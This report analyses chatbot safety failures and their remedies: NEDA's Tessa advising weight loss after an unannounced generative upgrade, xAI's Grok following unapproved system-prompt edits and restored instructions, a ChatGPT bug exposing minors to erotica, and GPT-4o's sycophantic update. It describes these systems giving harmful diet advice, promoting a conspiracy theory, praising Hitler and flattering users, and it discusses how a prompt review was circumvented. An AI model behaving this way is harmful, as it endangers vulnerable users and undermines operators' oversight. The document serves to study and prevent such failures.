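Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group, by about 0.2 standard deviations at both three and six months, a small effect by the usual convention. The chatbot group also had 2.13 times the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder at six months (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). If 80% of the waiting-list group had remained free of one, for example, about 89% of the chatbot group would have. Overall symptoms of eating disorders improved more in the chatbot group at three months but not at six, and the trial found no difference between the groups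 in depression, anxiety or acceptance of thinness as an ideal.

A waiting list is a weak comparison because some of the benefit may come from receiving any help at all. Still, the trial gave NEDA reasonable evidence that a chatbot with expert-written replies had a modest benefit.

### The upgrade and the weight-loss advice

Cass had run Tessa for NEDA free of charge from the start. Its founder, Michiel Rauws, told the Wall Street Journal (*How a Chatbot Went Rogue*, 2023) that the company added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022. He told NPR it was part of a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature", which could generate new replies. NEDA says it believed Tessa was still running on the original system. On 26 May 2023, at least five months after the upgrade, Fortune (2023) still cited Tessa's creator as saying that the chatbot had a limited number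 of programmed responses.

Two days earlier, NPR had reported that NEDA was closing its telephone and text helpline while promoting Tessa. Many people went to the website to test the chatbot, and traffic rose by 600% over the holiday weekend. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It offered healthy eating tips and, as she asked for more detail, told her to count calories and aim for steady weight loss.

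Alexis Conason, a psychologist, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and that her therapist had advised her against losing weight. According to The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023), Tessa still suggested more exercise and told her how far to cut her calories. Cass had restricted the feature to authoritative sources, but that could not prevent such advice, because doctors consider it generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, even though it is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

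NEDA's vice-president for communications called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie" in an Instagram comment. Maxwell sent screenshots and says the comment then disappeared. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after receiving the screenshots.

The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) reports that, according to NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, Cass found unhealthy content in about 25 of the weekend's 25,000 messages. That rate of one in a thousand is based on all messages, whatever their subject. It would be more useful to know how often Tessa gave unhealthy advice to people who asked about losing weight, but the reports do not include that figure.

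### What NEDA and Cass each say

NEDA's explanation changed several times. After the denial, Thompson blamed a "bug". The association then told the news outlet Cheddar that someone had hacked the chatbot, and that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Cass's account explains the chatbot's behavior without a hack. By June, Thompson said that Cass had made the change without consulting NEDA, which "did not and would not have approved" it.

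Rauws says that the change was part of NEDA's contract and that Cass kept to its terms. When the Wall Street Journal first asked about Tessa, however, he said that some of the company's chatbots had generative AI but did not say whether Tessa was one of them.

The two sides' accounts of consultation may both be true, since a contract can let a supplier upgrade its software without asking each customer. But they disagree about whether the arrangement allowed generated replies, and the news reports quote no contract clause that would settle it. Even if Cass had the right to make the change, it could still have been unsafe. Rauws defended it by citing the restricted sources, the disclaimers on answers and the company's quick corrections, but none of these is a test before release.

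NEDA had also received warnings. In October 2022 it forwarded screenshots to Cass in which Tessa urged a user to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws told NPR that this text was prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it. If both are right, someone had added to the researchers' script, so the safety of a chatbot limited to prewritten replies depends on controlling who can edit them.

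Rauws describes another incident in early 2023, in which NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature and Cass corrected it. Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means. If it happened as he says, someone at NEDA had seen a generated answer before May, though perhaps without realising it was generated.

### Why the trial no longer applied

Experts can read every reply a chatbot might send if the replies are prewritten. An otherwise harmless reply can still cause harm if it is the wrong answer to a particular message, but the team had found and corrected many such mismatches. Reviewers can only test a sample of generated replies, because there is no complete list of them.

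Samples are poor at ruling out rare failures. If a share $h$ of answers is harmful, the chance that $n$ independent test answers include no harmful one is

$$(1 - h)^n.$$

For $h = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this is about 5%. A tester who read 3,000 answers without finding a harmful one could be only 95% confident that the rate was below one in a thousand, the rate Cass reported for the holiday weekend. The test questions would also have to resemble the real ones. A sample from quiet months would probably have contained few of the dieting questions that visitors asked that weekend.

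The upgrade may have left the eight conversations unchanged, and women who followed only those may have benefited as before. But when the chatbot tested in the trial received an unexpected question, it replied that it had no answer, and the new feature appears to have replaced that reply with a generated one. Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content.

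Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, attribute the failure to weak change control, unmanaged supplier risk and missing output checks. They wrongly describe Tessa as purely scripted, but their diagnosis fits the generative version better than a scripted one. They propose a filter that searches each answer for terms such as calorie targets and weigh-ins, also has a language model judge the answer, and blocks it if either check fails. Such a filter would probably have stopped the advice Maxwell received. It would protect against a supplier's upgrade only if the operator controlled the filter, since a supplier that can change how a chatbot writes its replies can usually change the filter too.

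Other teams in this field still use prewritten replies. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) tests a rule-based chatbot for people awaiting treatment.

### What an operator needs from its supplier

An operator that doesn't know about a change cannot test it or warn its users, so the supplier must give notice in advance. The notice should state what the chatbot will be able to do that it couldn't before. NEDA would have learned very little from "Enhanced question and answer feature", but "Tessa will write its own answers" would have been enough to prompt questions.

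The operator also needs the supplier to keep running the version the operator tested until the operator agrees to change it. This should cover the script, the filters, the configuration, any model, and the way the chatbot produces replies. Maintaining old versions costs the supplier money. Urgent security repairs can't wait for every customer's consent, so a contract might exempt those repairs if the supplier reports them promptly.

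If a supplier only has to give notice of an upgrade, an operator that objects must still accept it or close its chatbot. With a right to refuse, NEDA could have kept the prewritten replies while Cass upgraded its other customers.

Before an upgrade goes live, somebody has to test the new version on any limit it might affect. For Tessa, the tests needed to include questions about dieting from people who mention an eating disorder. Repeating old checks would not have been enough if they covered only the eight conversations. Conason's conversation took about 15 minutes, so a small charity could have run a few tests like it itself.

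None of this helps an operator that doesn't use its rights, and a customer that pays nothing has little power to demand them.

### Contract rules in 2025 and 2026

US federal purchasing rules cover some of these needs, but mostly as recommendations. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, applies to contracts that agencies advertise from about the end of September 2025. It requires contracts to let agencies test an AI system regularly and, when the tests are independent, to use data that the supplier can't see.

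The memorandum replaced 2024 guidance that apparently went further. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contractors under the earlier guidance would notify an agency of new AI features and get its acceptance before adding them. The 2025 memorandum lists notice as something to consider and omits the acceptance step.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed more specific terms in March 2026. The table compares that draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the memorandum.

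| What the operator needs | OMB memorandum, 2025 | GSA draft, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Agencies should consider requiring it before new AI features | Required within seven days after the supplier identifies a change that materially weakens safeguards |
| A fixed version | Not required; agencies may demand a return to the old version if a new one fails | Reasonable effort to offer old and new models side by side for 30 days, or 15 for minor versions |
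| Right to refuse an upgrade | None | None, though the government may suspend use |
| New test before release | Encouraged, through performance standards for new versions | Possible during the side-by-side period, but not required |

The draft's seven-day notice might not have helped NEDA, because it could arrive after the change had gone live and it depends on the supplier recognising that the change weakens a safeguard. Cass regarded its new feature as an improvement. Requiring suppliers to report any change in how a chatbot produces its replies would leave less to their judgement.

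The same draft would have protected some safeguards against unannounced changes but overridden others, by forbidding AI systems to refuse government requests on the basis of a supplier's own discretionary policies.

After industry objected, GSA issued a narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that this version gives separate duties to the companies that develop, host, configure and deliver a model. Crowell & Moring's summary does not mention the change-management terms. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August 2026, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

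Neither the memorandum nor the GSA clause would cover a charity's private arrangement with a supplier, so an operator like NEDA has these protections only if it negotiates them.

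## Grok, February and May 2025: employees change the system prompt

According to Elon Musk's company xAI, someone twice changed Grok's system prompt without approval in the first half of 2025. xAI trains Grok, runs it and offers it to users, so a supplier's upgrade could not change the chatbot unexpectedly, as happened with Tessa, whose software another company controlled.

Neither edit is known to have removed a refusal rule. But anyone who can add a sentence to a live prompt can usually delete one too, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists the system prompt among the company's means of enforcing refusals. The incidents therefore show how well xAI was protecting both its restrictions and its political neutrality.

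### February: a line in the search instructions

Days after xAI released Grok 3, an X user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of its instructions. VentureBeat reported that the instructions told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to The Decoder (2025), the line was in the search instructions. It didn't forbid the subject, so Grok would still answer a question about who spreads misinformation. The answer would look normal but leave out some of the evidence.

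Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change. In posts that Fortune (2025) quotes, he said an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. The company reversed the edit once users pointed it out. The weakness was that one person could change the instructions for a public product without anyone else's approval, whereas Babuschkin's explanation concerns the employee's judgement.

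Babuschkin also said that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked of Grok. The prompt included an instruction not to display it, which he described as a precaution against the text appearing in answers by accident. His post about openness had disappeared by July, when Willison quoted it from a screenshot.

Removing the line did not fully restore Grok's earlier answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in April Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected that xAI had trained the model further or adjusted its output. Different search results could also explain part of the shift. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about these other controls too.

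### May: from the edit to the explanation

On 13 May, Musk shared a video of white crosses beside a South African road. The original post claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it answered that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. The conspiracy theory that South Africa is committing a "white genocide" was in the news because Trump had just announced refugee status for a group of white South Africans.

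The next morning, at about 3:15 AM PST according to xAI, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X. That day, Grok began bringing up white genocide in answer to unrelated questions. According to The Decoder, New York Times investigative reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the behaviour, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it independently.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions that prompted Grok to bring up the subject, including how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and how much a baseball player had earned. When a user posted a video of a kitten playing in a sink, Grok's reply was about South Africa.

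Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then posted an explanation on the evening of Thursday 15 May. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) covered it at 9:50 PM Pacific time, so the explanation came less than 43 hours after the edit. xAI said it had reversed the change. The reports give no time for the reversal, so the best available sign is when the strange replies stopped.

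### How one instruction reached every subject

xAI said only that the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The wording in circulation comes from Grok itself, which users asked for its instructions. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* reproduces this version, in which Grok must treat white genocide as real and reflect that view in its replies "even if the query is unrelated". The forecasting group warns that Grok may have invented the text. Grok's statements about itself were certainly inconsistent: it told some users that it had instructions to treat the claim as real, and told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea.

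If the wording of the system prompt is roughly right, Grok was following the usual order of priority, in which the system prompt outranks the user. A reply that confirms a pitcher's salary and then discusses South Africa would satisfy both the system prompt and the user, and Grok sent a very similar one.

The reported instruction lacked the condition that a rule about a political subject ordinarily has, such as "if the user asks about South Africa", so it applied whether the user asked about the kitten or the crosses.

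When users complained, Grok would apologise for going off topic and then return to the subject of South Africa, because their complaints did not change the system prompt.

The reported text also included an instruction for Grok to acknowledge that the issue was complex. This could explain why many replies called the claim "highly debated" instead of simply asserting it, though Grok's training or the sources it found may have had the same effect.

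Instructions can also affect subjects that their author never considered. On 15 May, Grok questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews and suggested that "mainstream" sources might have manipulated the number for political reasons. The Decoder suggests that Grok may have applied a reported instruction to distrust mainstream narratives on South Africa to the Holocaust as well. Grok's wording fits this explanation, but the timing fits less well, because the South African replies had stopped the day before. xAI may not yet have removed the whole edit, or the answer may have had another cause. By 21 May, Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

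After Grok failed again in July, Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, gave a general reason to expect such effects. He told NPR, in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word.

Some people suggested that the command reached Grok through a connected tool rather than the system prompt. xAI's statement contradicts this, but outsiders cannot check either account without seeing the altered prompt.

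### What xAI left out

xAI admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." In a code review, a second person reads a proposed change before its release. So by May xAI had the kind of check that the February edit had shown it needed, but somebody bypassed it. xAI also said that the May edit violated its internal policies and core values, and that it had investigated thoroughly.

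xAI did not disclose who made the change or how that person avoided the review. Engadget noted that it also did not say what happened to the people involved. VentureBeat called the explanation "far from precise" about who was responsible and the technical details.

How the person changed the prompt matters more for judging the remedy than who they were. They might have had an administrator account that could publish prompts directly, or used an emergency procedure that skipped the review, or a colleague might have approved the edit without reading it. Withdrawing direct access would close the first route but would not stop a reviewer from approving edits unread. xAI has not confirmed any of these possibilities.

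Gizmodo speculated that Musk himself had made or ordered the edit. It noted that Grok had contradicted him the day before and that he was travelling in the Middle East, where it was early afternoon when the edit was made. These facts suggest a motive and show that he was probably awake, but they don't connect him to the change. Gizmodo admitted that it had no proof and that staff might have acted to please him.

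It also noted that the statement does not attribute the edit to an employee. An insider is still the most likely explanation, because the promised remedies concern employees. "Unauthorized modification" could also describe an edit by an outsider using a stolen account, but none of the reports contains evidence of that.

### The three remedies

xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and to set up a team that would watch for bad answers day and night. Only the first could have prevented the edit.

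xAI's review process would have stopped the employees' changes if the software that sends out the prompt had rejected any text without a recorded approval from a second person. Since xAI already had that process, another written rule would have added little. The approval requirement must also cover every account and key that can publish a change, as a stolen credential at Amazon showed in July 2025.

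A mandatory review would probably also have stopped the February edit, unless the reviewer too thought the edit would help. The review does not cover changes made to Grok in other ways, such as retraining or new search software, and it offers little protection when the company's leaders want the change.

There is no public evidence that xAI built this check. Its framework, dated 30 December 2025, describes access controls that protect the model from theft but has no rule on who may edit or approve a system prompt. The document mainly concerns catastrophic risks, so the company may have such a rule elsewhere. The gap still matters for refusals because the framework allows xAI to deploy a model that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions in testing, and a later edit to the prompt could change that rate.

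Publishing the prompt can reveal an edit but not prevent one. AI Futures Project argued that, with a public prompt, a rogue employee could not bias the model "without everyone knowing". This is true only if the public copy changes whenever the live one does. If someone has to copy the text by hand, an employee who has avoided the review will not post the edit. The May edit would then not have been on GitHub while Grok was following it. A public copy would still have helped a little, because users could have compared it with the instructions Grok was reciting.

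AI Futures Project expects the ordinary penalties for corporate lying to deter companies from publishing one prompt and using another, especially if the law protects whistleblowers. Those penalties may deter management from deliberate deception, but they would not stop one employee acting alone for a few hours. The group concedes that a patient manipulator could train a bias into the model, where no published prompt would show it, so it also wants companies to publish the rules they train their models to follow.

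Round-the-clock monitoring can shorten incidents such as the one in May, which began with an edit at 3:15 in the morning, when few people are at work. xAI said its monitoring team would handle bad answers that its automated systems missed. Users found the May fault quickly because the replies were public and absurd, but the February edit produced answers that looked ordinary. Someone reading them would have had no reason to suspect that a source was missing. A deleted refusal rule would probably be just as hard to notice.

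According to the December framework, xAI monitors Grok's public conversations and posts about it on X. The framework also says that outside reports are less useful for AI than for social media, because most people use AI in private. To find a fault on Grok's website, the team would therefore have to inspect private conversations or run its own test questions. Of the two, repeated test questions would have a better chance of catching a quiet edit like February's, provided one of them was about Musk.

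### The public prompts, May 2025 to September 2026

xAI published the prompts within days of its statement. The files are templates with switches, as the extract that AI Futures Project printed makes clear. One switch adds or removes the line about searching the web, for example, and another controls the lines about memory. A reader can therefore see what Grok might receive but not which lines were active in a particular conversation.

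According to the Future of Life Institute, the prompts xAI had published by November 2025 covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the reply bot on X, a feature that explains posts, and text that xAI places before requests from outside developers. The institute's list does not include Grok's personas, which are characters with their own instructions. 404 Media reported in *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* that Grok's website was exposing these prompts by accident. They included prompts for a therapist and for a character told to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. If the institute's list is complete, xAI had not chosen to publish some of Grok's most unusual instructions.

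In July 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported criticism of a new instruction that told Grok to assume the media were biased. Users could see and object to the change only after it took effect. Days later, xAI explained that a code update had caused Grok's antisemitic replies, and quoted an instruction about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison searched the history of the published prompts and could not find that instruction, which meant Grok had been running on text that the public copy had never contained.

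He called the manual process "clearly not adequate" and urged xAI to update the public files automatically whenever it released a new prompt. xAI did publish some later edits. In mid-July, after users found Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before answering, it added a line telling the model to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Another edit told the model not to trust information on websites about its identity, because a search for its surname had turned up a joke that called it "MechaHitler".

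In its November assessment, the Future of Life Institute still judged that xAI "regularly releases" its prompts. But in September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed the prompt collection as last updated on 18 November 2025, while several other xAI projects there had been updated in August and September. The collection also had 66 open issues and 27 open proposals for changes, although xAI had invited public feedback on every change it made to the prompts. Some of these entries may have been answered but not closed.

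Either Grok's prompts did not change for ten months or xAI stopped publishing the changes. The second is more likely, because xAI edited the prompts several times in July 2025 alone, but the public files are not enough to confirm it. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products, which implies that he either no longer thought xAI published its prompts or did not consider it a major lab.

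In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, the researcher DiResta warned in May 2025 that publishing the prompts might be "transparency theater" and end once it embarrassed Musk. Publication continued after the embarrassments of that July, and nothing public shows why the updates later stopped. She also asked for numbered versions, disclosure of manual changes made in response to news or executive decisions, and an auditable record of outputs. A dated log that included each prompt's release time would have shown when the May edit began and ended.

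xAI did publish a different set of instructions in July 2026, when it released the code of its programming assistant, Grok Build, after users discovered that the tool had been uploading their files. The main system prompt is in that code. Willison found that the release arrived as a single entry with no earlier history, so it showed the current instructions but not how they had changed.

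## Grok, July 2025: a code update restores old instructions

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a code update, which it said had accidentally added old instructions to the bot's prompt. In May, xAI had promised to review employees' changes to the prompt, but it traced this fault to an update to other code.

### Sixteen hours on X

The fault affected the bot that replies when someone tags @grok in a post. According to xAI's statement, reproduced on the web page *Groks instructies*, the update took place at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. It changed code that runs at an earlier step than the bot, which restored instructions that xAI had retired. xAI noticed bad replies the next morning and disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 PM, a little over 16 hours after the update. It apologised and explained the fault late on Friday 11 July, according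 to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

Some of the worst replies followed a troll account's post about children who died in a Texas flood. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem. Grok chose Hitler and, when another user asked why, described camps. The incident was partly a failure to refuse, since xAI admitted that Grok had matched earlier posts instead of "refusing to respond to unsavory requests".

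xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause and that no other service using its models was affected. *No Grok No*, a commentary from that week, likewise found no reports of such replies from the private version of Grok. After the shutdown, users could still talk to that version, as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported. If both products used the same model, the difference must have come from something around it, such as the prompt or the thread. However, outsiders can't see private conversations, so similar replies there could have gone unreported.

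### Removing instructions to find the cause

The restored text contained 11 instructions. Several look harmless, such as those to reply in the language of the post and to leave out links. xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the responsible lines. An ablation removes part of a system to see what changes.

xAI did not publish its procedure, but the simplest version removes one instruction at a time. Engineers collect threads that led to bad replies and generate many new replies with all the instructions in place. They then delete one instruction, generate the replies again, restore the instruction and move on to the next. If $r(S)$ is the share of bad replies under the full set of instructions $S$, the effect of instruction $i$ is

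$$\Delta_i = r(S) - r(S \setminus \{i\}).$$

Suppose 20% of replies are bad with all 11 instructions, 8% without the tone instruction and 20% without the links instruction. Removing the tone instruction then prevents 12 bad replies in every 100, while removing the links instruction prevents none. Testers need many replies for each version of the prompt, because a model can answer the same message differently each time.

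Deleting one instruction at a time can miss instructions that have the same effect. If either of two lines is enough to make Grok copy a hateful tone, deleting only one changes nothing, so both appear harmless. Engineers therefore also need to delete some lines together. Testing every combination of 11 instructions would take $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ versions, so in practice they would test the groups most likely to be responsible.

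xAI named three instructions as responsible. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines sometimes led Grok to ignore its core values in order to make a reply engaging. They also made it reinforce any leaning users had already introduced into a thread, including hate speech. xAI blamed the tone instruction in particular for making Grok prioritize consistency with earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

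The usual ranking of instructions helps to explain how such a bland sentence could have this effect. Posts in a thread come from users and should rank below the system prompt. But if the system prompt tells the model to reflect their tone, those posts gain some of the system prompt's authority. A hateful reply in a hateful thread then follows the highest-ranked instruction, without any user having to override the system prompt.

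### Rival explanations

Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. He later blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. Both remarks fit xAI's account, since a bot that copies the tone of a thread is easy to steer. But Engadget reported that Grok made some of the Nazi references unprompted, which compliance alone does not explain.

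xAI had also changed the prompt on purpose two days before the incident. On Sunday 6 July, it added published instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. Wyatt Walls, the X user who had posted Grok's instructions in February, said that the same change removed warnings about relying on X posts and search results. CBS News considered the new lines likely key factors in the antisemitic replies. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, told CNN that added words sometimes have little effect and sometimes push a model "over a tipping point".

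Some of the replies came before the code update, so it cannot explain all of them. *Did You Try 'Improved' Grok?* (Amin, 2025), published about 27 hours before the update, reported replies that blamed "Jewish execs". Daily Dot mentions strange replies from as early as 5 July, which was also before the published prompt changed. Musk had announced on 4 July that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", but he didn't say how.

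The early replies about Jewish film executives were milder than those of 8 July and mostly attributed the claims to critics or theories. The restored instructions could therefore explain why Grok later praised Hitler, but not how the antisemitic replies began.

*No Grok No* suggested that xAI had also trained the model further, arguing that the published line about political incorrectness would not have had such an effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The doubt about that line is reasonable, but the commentary appeared before xAI disclosed the restored instructions.

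The New York Times later used xAI's programming interface to ask Grok 41 political questions under published prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt but named the left under the July one. The deliberate changes affected Grok's answers to political questions, but the test did not include the restored instructions or the threads on X.

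xAI's removal tests leave a similar gap. If xAI ran them with the 6 July prompt in place, they could show that the three lines were needed to produce the bad replies, but not that those lines would have been enough under an older prompt. At least part of the restored text had been in use before. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes the line "You are extremely skeptical" from the prompt that xAI published in May. If the whole set had once been live without similar results, something else must have contributed in July, and the 6 July changes are an obvious candidate.

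To separate these causes, xAI could rerun the original threads with the prompts from before and after 6 July, each with and without the restored instructions, and publish the rate of bad replies for all four runs. Comparing the results with those from an older version of the model would show whether training played a part.

The Decoder called xAI's explanation "a flimsy excuse" in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"* and traced the problem to Musk's efforts to give Grok his own politics. It said the outdated text included permission to be politically incorrect, but xAI's list of restored instructions does not. xAI may well have wanted a more right-wing chatbot without wanting one that praised Hitler.

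*No Grok No* warns that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything that led to a reply. People also shared the most shocking examples, and xAI gave no total, so the failure rate cannot be calculated.

### Checking the text that reaches the model

Application code assembles the model's input from several sources. For Grok, these include templates, search results and the posts in a thread. When xAI corrected two faults in Grok 4 a week later, it changed instructions in two separate files (Willison, 2025).

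A reviewer who reads only the visible prompt can approve it while the model receives different instructions. Reading the code change may not reveal this either. If the old instructions are in a file that the update doesn't touch, the reviewer may see only the altered condition that switches them back on.

A more reliable check examines the final prompt after all other code has added its part, just before the model receives it. The software replaces whatever should vary, such as the thread, the search results and the date, with fixed placeholders. It then calculates a hash of the resulting text, a short code that almost certainly changes if even one character does, and compares it with the hashes of approved prompts. A template with five on/off switches has up to $2^5 = 32$ approved versions.

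Under this check, the 11 restored instructions would have produced an unknown hash at the first reply, even a harmless one. The software could then have alerted staff or reverted to the last approved prompt. The check would not catch a bad instruction that someone had approved, or hateful text in the thread itself.

A log of the final prompt also helps engineers investigate a bad reply by rerunning the exact input that led to it. The log will contain users' posts or private messages, so the operator should restrict access and limit how long it keeps the data. xAI said it had deleted the restored instructions, rebuilt the system and added "observability systems", meaning tools that record what running software does. It did not say whether these tools record the final prompt.

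### Staged release and off switches

In a staged release, an update goes first to a small share of traffic and reaches everyone only if the results look normal. xAI's statement does not indicate that the company released the 7 July update this way. Suppose a bot sends 50,000 replies an hour and a fault makes 1% of them harmful. The table shows how many harmful replies the bot would send depending on how the update was released.

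| Share of traffic with the fault | Time until someone stops it | Replies sent with the fault | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 hour | 500 | 5 |
| 1% | 16 hours | 8,000 | 80 |
| 100% | 1 hour | 50,000 | 500 |
| 100% | 16 hours | 800,000 | 8,000 |

The full release that runs for 16 hours does 1,600 times as much harm as the small one that runs for an hour. Limiting the traffic reduces the harm by a factor of 100, and stopping the fault sooner reduces it by a further factor of 16.

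A small first stage gives monitors fewer replies to examine, but 500 would usually be enough to catch this fault. If 1% of replies are harmful, the chance that none of the 500 is harmful is $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1%. If the fault affected only one reply in 1,000, that chance would be about 61%, and the update would probably pass. Catching a rarer fault therefore requires a longer first stage or test messages chosen to provoke it.

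The traffic still on the old version also provides a comparison. X always has some hateful threads, so a few bad replies might not be due to the update. If the new version produces bad replies ten times as often as the old one in the same hour, the update is the likely cause.

Staff also need a quick way to stop a fault. Reverting to the previous version keeps the service running, but staff must know which change to undo, whereas they can switch a bot off without knowing the cause. xAI could disable the bot on X without closing the private version, so the shutdown did not affect every user.

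A switch that disables only part of a chatbot can leave gaps. *No Grok No* reports that for a time Grok could answer only with images, and one user noticed that it was trying to reply to people with them. An operator should therefore test the switch in advance, and decide who may use it at night and how many bad replies justify using it.

### What the promised monitoring achieved

xAI had promised in May that a team would watch for bad answers around the clock. Two months later, the bot still ran for 16 hours after the faulty update. In the May incident, before that promise, the strange replies had stopped within a few hours. Two incidents are too few to judge the team, but they offer no sign that xAI had become faster at stopping a fault.

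Part of the delay came after xAI had detected the problem. xAI says it saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate at once. Even if that was just before noon, the bot kept running for more than three hours afterwards, which would add about 1,600 harmful replies at the invented rates in the table. xAI said it disabled the bot because of "increased abusive usage", so the growing number of people provoking Grok may have influenced that decision more than the first warning did.

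The deliberate changes of 6 July may also have made monitoring harder. Once xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, monitors could have mistaken an offensive reply for the intended result. Monitors need examples of what the bot must never post, whatever its current political instructions. Grok had already blamed Jewish executives in public replies a day before the code update, and a clear rule against such replies might have led xAI to act sooner.

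### The ChatGPT bug of April 2025

ChatGPT had a fault in April 2025 that was much harder for outsiders to see. TechCrunch reported on 28 April that the chatbot would write erotica for accounts belonging to minors and had sometimes encouraged them to ask for it. OpenAI blamed a bug and told TechCrunch it was "actively deploying a fix", according to *OpenAI is fixing a bug that may have let kids talk dirty* (2025), a Mashable article. The company said its policies did not allow such replies to users under 18.

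OpenAI confirmed the fault but, as Hypertext pointed out, did not describe the bug. It could have been in the code, the prompt, a filter or the way ChatGPT handled a user's age, so nobody outside the company can say whether checking the final prompt would have caught it.

ChatGPT's replies are private, unlike the Grok bot's, and TechCrunch found the fault by testing the safeguards itself. An operator whose refusal policy depends on age should do the same after every update, using test accounts for both minors and adults, because tests with only adult accounts would miss this fault.

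## GPT-4o, April 2025: a model update passes its tests

xAI traced Grok's July fault to text that a code update had restored by accident. Three months earlier, OpenAI had released a faulty update on purpose, after testing and approving it. The update was a retrained version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a review of the incident, the company says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

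In this update, ChatGPT lost a behavioural safeguard, instilled by training, that had kept it from simply telling people what they wanted to hear. It did not lose a topic restriction, and OpenAI did not report that it refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals also depend on training, so an update can weaken them without anyone editing a rule.

### How separate improvements combined

To update the model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight it gives each one.

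The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

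OpenAI has not published its reward formula, but a weighted sum of two signals shows how this could happen:

$$R = w\, r_{\text{main}} + (1 - w)\, r_{\text{users}}.$$

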